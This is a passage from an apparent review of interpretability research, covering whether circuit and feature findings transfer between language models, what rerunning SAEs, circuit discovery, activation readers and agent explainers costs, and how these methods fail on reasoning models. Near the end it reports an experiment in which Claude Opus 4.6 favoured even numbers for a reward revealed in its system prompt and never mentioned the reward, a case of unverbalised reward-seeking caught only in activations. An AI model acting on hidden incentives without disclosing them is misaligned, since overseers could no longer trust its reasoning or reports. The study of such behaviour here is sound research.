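- If both networks represent length in the same way, with a variance of 3, but their representations of the answer are unrelated, with a variance of 1, then CKA is $3^2/(3^2+1^2)=0.9$.
- If instead they represent the *answer* in the same way and their larger directions are unrelated, CKA is $1^2/(3^2+1^2)=0.1$.

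CKA gives a much lower score to the networks that agree on the answer. It gives the most weight to whatever varies most in the activations, whether or not the model uses it. A low score in late layers could therefore mean that the models reason differently, or that they reason similarly but their activations also contain a lot of unrelated information.

Elsewhere, the paper reports an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for post-decision layers, and Usama and Chang do not explain the difference. They attribute a score of exactly zero at the first layer, before any processing, to the models' different vocabularies, but the cause might be simpler. If every prompt ended in the same token, that layer's activations would be identical for all 800 problems, and subtracting the average would leave only zeros.

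Some of the paper's other results are more convincing because they compare CKA with what the models did. Pairs of models were more similar on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same one (0.906). They were also more similar on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), although this pattern reversed for mathematics. Usama and Chang suggest that the reversal occurs because there are only a few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to do similar things, but they admit that they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

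They also trained probes to predict from one model's activations whether its answer would be right, and applied them to other models. The probes were 66% accurate, barely better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probes relied on changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a larger test.

These results are a good reason not to infer shared circuits from similar representations. The argument from Huh and colleagues' hypothesis already relied on that inference without supporting it. The results are much weaker evidence that late-layer circuits fail to carry over. Tigges and colleagues looked for name movers directly and found them across Pythia sizes.

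### Does the type of attention matter?

Many findings about circuits come from GPT-2 and Pythia, in which every attention head has its own *queries*, *keys* and *values*. A query expresses what a head is looking for, a key determines whether a token matches, and a value is what the head copies from it. This is multi-head attention. Many newer models save memory with *grouped-query attention*, in which several heads share keys and values. If a layer has $h$ query heads and $n_{kv}$ key-value heads, head $i$ computes

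$$\mathrm{Attn}_i=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_iK_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor},\qquad r=\frac{h}{n_{kv}}$$

where $d$ is the length of each query, and the rounded-down index $\lfloor i/r\rfloor$ selects the keys and values that head $i$'s group shares. This could plausibly change how circuits form, so that findings from older models would stop applying to newer ones.

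Usama and Chang report that disabling a single attention head can change more answers in multi-head models than in grouped-query models, but the difference disappears when two mislabeled models are reclassified. They disabled individual heads in six models and recorded the largest share of 30 correct answers that any one head could change. The maximum was 43% to 63% in the four models they label multi-head and 20% in the two they label grouped-query. But two of the four "multi-head" models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Qwen-2.5-3B, belong to the Qwen2.5 family, which uses grouped-query attention. The 1.5-billion-parameter model has 12 query heads per layer but only two key-value heads, and it had the highest rate of all six models, 63%. With the labels corrected, the grouped-query models range from 20% to 63%.

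Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, from which those head counts come, has the labels right and reports a difference in the opposite direction. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on three tasks, removing heads one at a time in order of importance until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The table gives the number of heads removed, from the smallest model to the largest:

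| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | no working circuit, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts known to every model in the family | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

(For the smallest Qwen model, the text of the paper gives eight heads for facts where its table gives one.)

Venkatesh argues that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in a few heads, which would make many modern models easier to study than older ones. The pattern is striking, but attention type may not be the cause. The study's multi-head models are all Pythias and its grouped-query models are all Qwens, and the two families also differ in training data, vocabulary and training recipe. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says settling the question would require matched models trained with and without grouped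 queries.

The counts aren't quite comparable either. Removing one key-value head from Qwen2.5-1.5B disrupts six query heads at once, which is half the attention in that layer. In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive head for both names and facts is in the first layer. Damage there could easily disrupt every later layer, in which case Venkatesh has found a head the whole model depends on instead of a circuit for names. Venkatesh's control for the name task, removing a random head from a middle layer, doesn't rule this out. It would help to apply Li and Subramani's test and see whether removing the same head also ruins unrelated tasks.

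The clearest example of findings that don't carry over comes from three sizes of Qwen model. In the smallest, the most important head for choosing names is in layer 23 and the most important one for recalling facts is in layer 4. In the two larger models, both are in layer 0. A researcher who relied on the smallest model's layers to find these heads in the next size up would have looked in the wrong place. Three sizes are too few, however, to establish the sudden threshold that Venkatesh describes.

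### Features

The universality hypothesis also covers features, which researchers mostly find in language models with SAEs. As with circuits, it makes sense to check how consistent SAE results are on a single model before comparing models.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports on SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Paulo and Belrose found that features also differed between runs across three language models and several types of SAE. They concluded that an SAE's features are a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

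Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at which features fail to come back. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. If $e_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in one SAE, and $e_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of feature $j$ in the $k$-th of the other $N=95$, the feature's reappearance rate is

$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i,\,e_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}$$

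which is the fraction of the other SAEs that contain a feature pointing in nearly the same direction. The average was about 0.75. Most features came back either in almost every run or in almost none.

The gap between 30% and 75% is probably due more to the model, layer and dictionary size than to how the two teams matched features, since Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same matches with a stricter one-to-one rule. The gap also means there is no single figure for how reproducible SAE features are.

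Removing the stable features damaged the SAE's reconstructions and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. More unstable features were removed because they are active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details. Substrings came up in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Two SAEs seem to divide up that region differently. The claim that the model represents word fragments in this region therefore does hold, but the claim that it has a particular feature may not, even for a second SAE on the same model.

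Both studies keep the language model fixed, so they don't measure how many features two different models share. They do show that such a comparison would need a baseline from two SAEs trained on the same model. If only 30% of features matched between two models, the models might be very different, or two SAEs trained on just one of them might also have matched on only 30%.

### Planning a rhyme, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6

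In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested one finding more directly on a much later model, Claude Haiku 3.5. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, its activations contained features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed these features, the model often wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it could end the line with "green" instead. The planned word also influenced the words that led up to it.

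Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, note that this evidence consisted of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders could not reproduce. They looked for the same thing in 23 open Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,050 opening lines from ten groups of rhyming words. To move a model from one rhyme to another, they took its average activation on lines with the second rhyme, subtracted its average on lines with the first, and added the difference to the activation at a single token, either the last word of the line or the line break.

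This worked in nearly all the models, producing the new rhyme about as often as the models normally rhymed correctly. Maar and colleagues also removed the last word from the models' second lines and asked for a new ending without showing the first line. All the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line already made that rhyme more likely. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters.

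In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied where the information about a rhyme is when the model uses it. With probes, they could read the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested. They then replaced the activation there with one from a line that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme 63% of the time at the best layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it did almost nothing at any layer, whereas replacing the activation at the word they had to rhyme with worked throughout. These two models seem to keep referring back to that word. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads move most of the information to the line break, around layer 30.

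Whether Haiku's rhyme planning carries over therefore depends on which claim is meant. In nearly all these models, the coming rhyme shapes the words before it. Gemma-3-27B also stores the plan at the line break, but the largest Qwen and Llama models do not, even though a probe would have suggested that they did.

In May 2026 Anthropic repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), using an activation reader, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. At the line break after "grab it", the reader's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, converted the difference back into a vector, and added it to Opus 4.6's activations at that one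 token. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

The finding thus held in a considerably more capable model. Beyond being able to rhyme, Opus 4.6 had information about the ending at the line break and used it, which is more than Ma and Rui found in Llama-3.1-70B. But the evidence comes from a single couplet, in a model from the same developer. The couplet had also been public since Lindsey and colleagues used it, and the unsteered Opus 4.6 completed it with the same line as Haiku 3.5, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Opus 4.6 may have seen the line in training, in which case the activations could partly reflect memory. Testing a set of new couplets would settle this with little work. Nobody has shown that the two Claude models use corresponding heads or the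 same steps to get from "grab it" to "rabbit".

### No large jump in capability

None of these comparisons shows what happens to a finding when a model becomes much more capable. Researchers can compare a task's circuit between two models only if both can do the task, so they choose tasks that their weakest model can manage. The largest model in Tigges and colleagues' study was 40 times the size of the smallest, but all except the smallest ended up performing about equally well, so there was little pressure for the larger models to develop different ways of doing these tasks. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, would show different trends.

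The step from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6 is the largest increase in capability among the circuit and feature comparisons, but Haiku could already write the couplet. Usama and Chang's models ranged from 24.5% to 80.1% accuracy on the 800 problems, but the study compared overall similarity instead of tracing how a weak and a strong model solved the same problem. The most useful test would trace the circuits for one task in an older model that does it crudely and a newer model that does it far better. If the newer model had refined the old algorithm, that would be evidence against reorganization. If it had replaced the algorithm, researchers would learn how much of their earlier explanation was still useful.

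## How rerunnable methods work and what each rerun costs

If a finding doesn't carry over to a new model, someone has to rerun the method that produced it. For a steering vector, this takes two prompts and some tuning. Other methods require researchers to train new tools, sometimes as large as the model itself. The methods also build on one another. Before an agent can explain a new model's SAE features, someone has to train the SAE, so a rerun that seems to take little work may depend on one that takes a lot.

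### Sparse autoencoders

To train an SAE, researchers need a model and a lot of text, but no labels. They run the model on billions of tokens, record its activations at one place in the network, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation $x$ from as few features as possible. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, did this for Google's open Gemma 2 models by minimizing

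$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\lVert f\rVert_0$$

Here $\hat x$ is the reconstruction, $\lVert f\rVert_0$ is the number of active features, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each active feature. The SAE also learns a threshold for each feature and sets the feature to zero when its strength is below that threshold.

The result is a dictionary of directions without names. Language models usually supply the names. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, use a typical procedure:

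1. Collect passages in which the feature is especially active.
2. Have a language model describe what they have in common.
3. Give only this description to a second model, which predicts how active the feature will be on new passages.
4. Score the description by the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

The training is unsupervised, but the names depend on which patterns another model can pick out and put into words.

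Both steps have to be redone for a new model, and doing this thoroughly is a big job. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million features in total. They covered three places in every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, but only a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter one. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used more than 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes) of disk space.

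Training a single SAE takes much less compute than training a full suite. Using eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, Lieberum and colleagues could train an SAE with 131,000 features on 4,096 activations every 45 milliseconds. At that rate, 8 billion activations take about a day. Someone who already knows which layer matters can therefore avoid most of the compute needed for a full suite, although they also have to run the model to get the activations.

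Activations are hard to store because they take up far more space than text. According to *Llama Scope* (2024), a token of text takes up 2 bytes, while its activation in Llama-3.1-8B takes up 4,096 times as much. The *Llama Scope* team therefore generated activations during training. The model filled a buffer, the SAE trained on its contents in random order, and the model refilled the buffer whenever half had been used. Lieberum and colleagues saved all their activations in advance because they wanted to try many settings on the same data. They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them once more. They add that this balance would change if researchers already knew the right settings, so a rerun with a settled recipe could need much less storage than the original.

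The recipe has not stayed the same so far. For the next generation of models, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covered every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, added tools that span several layers, and changed the training loss. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the new loss helps with feature absorption, a fault in which a general feature (say, for cities) fails to activate in cases where a more specific one (for Paris) does. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data for this release, roughly five times as much as for the first, and trained more than a trillion parameters. Part of the increase went to better coverage, so not all of it was needed to repeat the same work on a newer model.

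People still have to choose the layers, the dictionary size and the penalty, and then judge whether the result is good. Lieberum and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed way to measure this. Someone also has to find the few features that are relevant to a given question among thousands or millions of others.

### Automated circuit discovery

Path patching tests one connection at a time, which soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 9,504 pairs in which one head sits in an earlier layer than the other. Testing them all directly would take 9,504 altered runs for each pair of sentences, even if the MLPs were left out.

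*Attribution patching* estimates all these effects at once by using slopes. Suppose part $u$ of the network feeds into a later part $v$. Let $a_u$ be the output of $u$ on the original sentence and $a'_u$ its output on the altered one, and let $m$ be the score that researchers care about, such as the gap between "Mary" and "John". The effect of patching this connection is then roughly

$$\Delta m\approx(a'_u-a_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}$$

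where the derivative measures how quickly $m$ changes as $v$'s input, $x_v$, changes. Two ordinary runs supply the outputs. One backward pass, the calculation that developers also use to train networks, supplies the derivative for every part. Three passes thus replace thousands.

The approximation assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change in input. If an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to "Mary", a small change in its input makes almost no difference, so the slope is close to zero. The method would then miss the effect of a large change, which might redirect the head completely. A common variant reduces this problem by averaging the slopes at several points between the two inputs.

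Attribution patching requires no training, so the only computation a rerun needs is passes through the new model. But people still have to design the task, the altered inputs and the score, and work out what the selected parts of the model do.

Connections between SAE features are harder to test because there are so many of them. Two layers with 24,576 features each have about 600 million possible connections. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose a method called CircuitLasso, which doesn't intervene on the model at all. It records the strengths of the features in an earlier layer, $Z_i$, and a later one, $Z_j$, over many examples, and looks for weights $A$ that predict the later features from the earlier ones:

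$$\hat A=\arg\min_A\;\lVert Z_j-A^{\top}Z_i\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert A\rVert_1$$

The second term penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. The nonzero weights are the proposed connections, which always run from the earlier layer to the later one. A similar calculation links features to the final answer.

Yin and colleagues compared the methods on 17 small transformers with known circuits. Here the components were ordinary parts of the network instead of SAE features:

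| Method | Average number of wrong or missing connections | Average time on one A100 chip |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |
| Attribution patching with averaged slopes | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as the better version of attribution patching and took a third of the time. Missed connections made up 81% of its errors.

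The time savings were larger with SAE features. In one experiment, Yin and colleagues wanted to stop a classifier from using gender when it guessed people's professions from their biographies. On Gemma 2 9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to select 59 features at one layer, while an intervention-based method took 908 seconds to select 71. These times don't include the work people then did to identify which selected features were related to gender, or the training of the SAEs, which came from Gemma Scope.

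CircuitLasso is fast because it relies on correlation, so Yin and colleagues warn against treating its weights as exact causal effects. In GPT-2 small, it connected a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self", probably because the two often occur in the same sentences. For a safety question, researchers would still want to intervene on the proposed connections, but they would have far fewer to test.

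### Activation oracles and Predictive Concept Decoders

Someone has to interpret the output of SAEs and circuit discovery, whereas activation readers produce text. *Activation oracles* are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several for Claude Opus 4.6. They first trained one version to reproduce up to 50 tokens of the text leading up to an activation, then trained it on questions whose answers researchers knew from the context. For example, if an earlier message had asked the assistant to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, a good answer to a question about the assistant's next reply would mention the paradox.

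The question stage is supervised, so it can cover only what researchers can establish in some other way. Using an oracle for anything else, such as a hidden goal, relies on generalization.

Huang and colleagues at Transluce reduced this dependence in their Predictive Concept Decoders, the system behind Steinhardt's proposal for trained interpretability assistants. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An *encoder* converts each activation $a$ into a short list of active concepts and then back into a vector:

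$$a'=W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a+b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

TopK keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts and sets the others to zero. A *decoder*, a copy of Llama with a small trainable addition, receives $a'$ and a question. The encoder never receives the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions.

Most of the training uses ordinary web text. Huang and colleagues cut a passage into three stretches of 16 tokens and ran Llama on the first two. The decoder received the encoded activations from the middle stretch and had to predict the last one, $s_1,\dots,s_{16}$:

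$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{16}\log p\big(s_t\mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1},\,a'\big)$$

This needs no labels. But because the target is the web page's actual continuation, not what Llama would have written, training rewards concepts that help predict the text whether or not Llama uses them. Huang and colleagues also trained on Llama's own predictions, which worked slightly less well.

After 72 million tokens, they froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as the user's marital status. They trained it on 78 attributes and held back gender and age for testing. If it had first been trained on enough web text, the decoder did about as well on these two as a similar reader with access to the full activations. When a harmful request was disguised, the decoder could also sometimes identify what Llama was about to do. It succeeded about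 half the time when the request was part of a story about a dream, compared with less than 30% for the other methods.

Researchers would have to remake almost everything for a new model. The encoder depends on Llama's activations, and the decoder is a copy of Llama. The questions are also partly specific to Llama, because the dataset includes only conversations in which its answers consistently reflected one assumption about the user. Researchers would have to repeat this process with a new model to find out which assumptions its answers reflect.

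Steinhardt's argument relies on assistants improving with more data, and the evidence for this is mixed. The decoder's performance on most tasks improved up to 72 million tokens, but the interpretability of its concepts began to level off at around 100 million. When both had enough data, SAEs with 50 active features overtook the decoder's concepts in interpretability. Huang and colleagues hope that a richer training objective or a better architecture will help.

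### Natural Language Autoencoders

A Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) is the kind of activation reader that Anthropic used on Opus 4.6's rhyming couplet. It describes an activation without needing a question, and training it doesn't require knowing what the activation represents. The idea is that a good description should contain enough information to rebuild the activation.

The NLA consists of two copies of the target model. In the first, the *verbalizer* (AV), the activation takes the place of one token in a fixed prompt, and the model writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the *reconstructor* (AR), keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation $h$ came from. It receives the description and produces a new activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together to minimize

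$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\Big[\lVert h-AR(z)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

Training can't start from two plain copies, because the verbalizer has never encountered an activation in place of a token and writes nonsense. It therefore has two stages:

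1. *Supervised start.* Claude Opus 4.5 receives snippets of text that break off at a random point. It describes the four or five things that a language model would most need to be "thinking about" there in order to continue. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the target model's activations at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically brings the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.
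2. *Reinforcement learning.* For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions. The reconstructor turns each into an activation, and training makes descriptions with a small error more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns from the verbalizer's latest descriptions. This raises the variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each improvement of the same size takes several times as much training as the last.

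Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, call the method "mostly unsupervised", which is more accurate than Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' description of it as unsupervised. The reinforcement learning uses no labels, but about half of the final score comes from imitating another model's guesses. These guesses also help keep the descriptions readable, as does a penalty on drifting too far during reinforcement learning. In some early runs without the guesses, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

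The summaries make a rerun easier because they describe the text rather than the model. Researchers can reuse them for every new model and only need to collect new activations. Anthropic used identical training data for its readers of Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. But the summaries contain nothing specific to the new model, so if that model represents a situation in a way that Opus 4.5 wouldn't have predicted, the reader has to learn this during reinforcement learning.

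For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, and raised the variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. This covered only one layer, and the choice of layer can determine whether the reader's output mentions what an auditor is looking for. But researchers may not need a new reader every time they train the model further. Anthropic usually trains its readers on early snapshots of a Claude model, and they appear to work on other versions of the same model, though nobody has studied this carefully.

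Running a reader also takes a lot of compute. It generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also rules out, for now, using a reader for large-scale monitoring of a model during training. A probe or an SAE might need little enough compute for that.

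People have to choose which tokens to look at, read the descriptions for recurring themes, and check anything important with another method, because the descriptions sometimes include false details. Anthropic has released its training code and readers for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, so outsiders can do this work too. Lin and Chanin, who helped put these readers online, also tried giving them SAE features instead of activations. Some of the resulting descriptions were reasonable, so this approach could help people name features with fewer resources, but Lin and Chanin stress that the test was unscientific and that they don't know why it sometimes works.

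### Agents that form and test hypotheses

Language models can also do some of the experimental work. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system called InterpAgent with two parts. One finds features that are more active on one group of prompts than on others, such as Spanish text compared with other languages. The other tries to explain a given feature:

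1. Propose a hypothesis, such as "expressions of knowledge about technology".
2. Write 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't.
3. Run them through the model and score the hypothesis on seven measures, some of which rely on the judgement of a language model.
4. Revise the hypothesis where it did worst, and repeat.

In this example, the agent discovered that the feature actually responded to informal French.

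Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the original one-shot description of each feature with up to four revisions. A revision was best for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini was the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These results don't establish their conclusion that revision helps, because with four revisions and one original, a revision would be best 80% of the time if all five were equally good. Gemini and Claude are close to that figure. GPT-4o mini is well below it, and its original description was best more often than the one from any single round of revision.

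A test with a known answer provides better evidence. Other researchers had manually identified four neurons that handle quotation marks in a small model of Python code. InterpAgent found two of them with only the groups of prompts to guide it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had good explanations for the two misses. One neuron responds to both kinds of quotation mark, so it doesn't distinguish the groups, and the other works on a quantity they didn't measure.

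The search is supervised, because someone has to supply the groups of prompts. Supplying them is easy for Spanish or Python but much harder for deception, where researchers may not know which examples belong in which group.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, instead had agents try to explain what each part does in a circuit that another method had already located. Their system, HyVE, observes a part's activity, proposes a role for it, and writes code for an experiment that could refute the proposal. If the experiment refutes it, HyVE tries again, with up to three proposals per part.

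They tested it on 84 small transformers whose circuits they knew by construction, with 163 parts in total. The agent had to assign each part to one of five types, describe its role, and work out what the whole circuit does:

| Underlying model | Correct type | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct overall task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
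| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common type would score 44%, so the scores in the first column are less impressive than they look. In a sample that Khan and colleagues examined, the three stronger models' hypotheses nearly always followed from what the agents had observed. The problems came later, when experiments tested only part of a hypothesis or code didn't run.

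A correct description doesn't prove that the agent tested anything. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model. But it intervened on the circuit in only 15 cases, and in four others it guessed the task from the examples without loading the transformer.

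Khan and colleagues then tried HyVE on ten parts of Llama-3-8B related to adding three numbers. Claude explained eight correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had done best at identifying tasks on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, often because it treated a signal that correlates with the answer as a cause.

In one of the successful cases, the agent first proposed that one attention head was the main carrier of the third number. Disabling the head didn't change accuracy, so the agent rejected the idea and suggested that the head was a backup. When it disabled the two stronger heads as well, accuracy fell. Researchers had to find the same kind of backup arrangement by hand in GPT-2's name circuit. The agent's result is encouraging, though ten parts of one circuit are a small sample.

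Neither system requires new training for a new model. Agents also improve automatically when developers release better language models, and none of the other families do. People still have to supply the SAE, the prompts or the circuit, and check whether the agent's experiment tested its claim.

### Comparing the bills

The published costs use different units and start from different points:

| Rerun | Published cost | What the figure leaves out |
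|---|---|---|
| SAE suite for Gemma 2 | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute; about 20 pebibytes | Naming the features |
| SAE suite for Gemma 3 | About 110 petabytes; over a trillion trained parameters | Chip-hours |
| CircuitLasso on Gemma 2 9B | 107 seconds | The SAE; manual selection of features |
| Activation oracle for Claude Opus 4.6 | Up to 3 million training sequences in the first stage | Chip-hours; the question stage |
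| Predictive Concept Decoder for an 8-billion-parameter model | 72 million tokens of web text | Chip-hours; the question stage |
| NLA for one layer of a 27-billion-parameter model | 576 H100 chip-hours | The supervised start; about 500 tokens for every activation it describes |
| InterpAgent | $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini | The SAE; the prompts |
| HyVE | $0.40 to $1.76 per circuit | Locating the circuit |

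If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the reinforcement learning for the NLA costs about $1,700. A university group could afford that and a single SAE, but probably not a suite on the scale of Gemma Scope. The only figure for reading a commercial model is the activation oracle's, and it doesn't include chip-hours. A rerun on the largest commercial models would cost more, because each pass takes more compute and there may be more layers to cover.

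Small unit prices can also add up. A one-shot description of a feature costs $0.0002 with GPT-4o mini, or about $6,000 for all 30 million features in Gemma Scope. InterpAgent would cost about $180,000. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando project a price of just over $0.12 per feature with GPT-5.4, which would bring the total to $3.7 million. That is probably too low, since the same projection for GPT-4o mini is about a third of the cost they measured. In practice, researchers would explain only the features they need, but they would have to identify them first.

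Of everything a rerun requires, people's time is the least documented. In a rare comparison, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that the manual study of the Python model took about one researcher-day, while their system took less than two minutes. But the manual study found all four neurons and showed how they fit together in a circuit, and the two minutes don't include preparing the 16 groups of prompts.

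## When a rerun method fails, and how anyone would know

All these prices hold only if the rerun works. If a method doesn't run on a new model, researchers at least know they need another one. It's worse when the method runs and returns something plausible but wrong, because people may rely on it. Both problems already occur on current models.

### Models that reason in text

Path patching, attribution patching and SAEs all deal with a single pass through a network, which produces one token. A *reasoning model* writes out its thinking before it answers, which may take thousands of passes, each depending on the tokens from earlier passes. Google DeepMind thinks most interpretability work implicitly assumes a single pass and does not generalize to these models, even though most of the interesting behaviour in the most capable models now involves reasoning.

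Sampling is the main obstacle to using attribution patching across multiple passes. At the end of each pass, the model assigns a probability to every possible token and uses those probabilities to pick one at random. Attribution patching needs slopes, and a random choice between "so" and "wait" doesn't have one. The chosen token then becomes part of the input, so the model can carry out a much longer chain of steps than its layers allow in one pass.

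Interventions also become harder to interpret. If researchers change an activation early in the reasoning, the model may write completely different text from then on, so they can't compare the two runs word by word. If they edit a sentence by hand, they may create text the model would never have written, and its reaction may not tell them much about its normal behaviour.

The old tools could still be useful if researchers could identify and study the few passes that matter. Google DeepMind considers this tractable, but says it's unclear how to choose the passes without losing important information. Some older findings may also last. In a project the team supervised, researchers compared models before and after reasoning training using *model diffing*, which interprets only what changed between the internals of two related models. The differences were concentrated in a few habits, such as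 backtracking. The earlier models could already backtrack when forced to write "wait", but they didn't reliably do so at the right times. If this is typical, an explanation of how a model carries out one step might survive reasoning training, but researchers would need a new explanation of how it combines the steps.

### Resampling the reasoning

Two other projects that Google DeepMind supervised intervene on the written reasoning itself. They treat each sentence much as path patching treats an activation, as an intermediate state between the prompt and the answer. To measure how much sentence $s_k$ matters:

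1. Keep the reasoning up to the start of the sentence, let the model continue from there 100 times, and record how often it gets the right answer.
2. Do the same from the end of the sentence.
3. Subtract the first rate from the second.

$$I_k=P(\text{correct}\mid s_1,\dots,s_k)-P(\text{correct}\mid s_1,\dots,s_{k-1})$$

Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 45 of 100 continuations started just before the sentence "Wait, I should check the units", and in 85 of 100 started just after it. That sentence was probably a turning point. With 100 runs from each point, chance alone typically moves the difference by about 7 percentage points, so the method can detect large effects but not small ones. Testing every sentence in a 200-sentence chain of reasoning would take about 20,000 continuations.

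Resampling doesn't require access to activations, so researchers can rerun it on any model that reasons in text. But a sentence may look unimportant only because, without it, the model would have made the same point a line later. GPT-2's backup heads hide the importance of its name movers in the same way. Resampling also doesn't explain how the model came up with an important sentence. For that, Google DeepMind suggests studying the most important steps with standard tools.

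A more basic limitation is that the important step may never appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that revealed a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they used an activation reader to make a steering vector that changed "reward" to "penalty", the model gave odd numbers more often. So the model's activations contained information about the reward that its words did not. This is a toy example, and the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and apparently doesn't occur in the public version of the model.

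### If models reasoned in vectors

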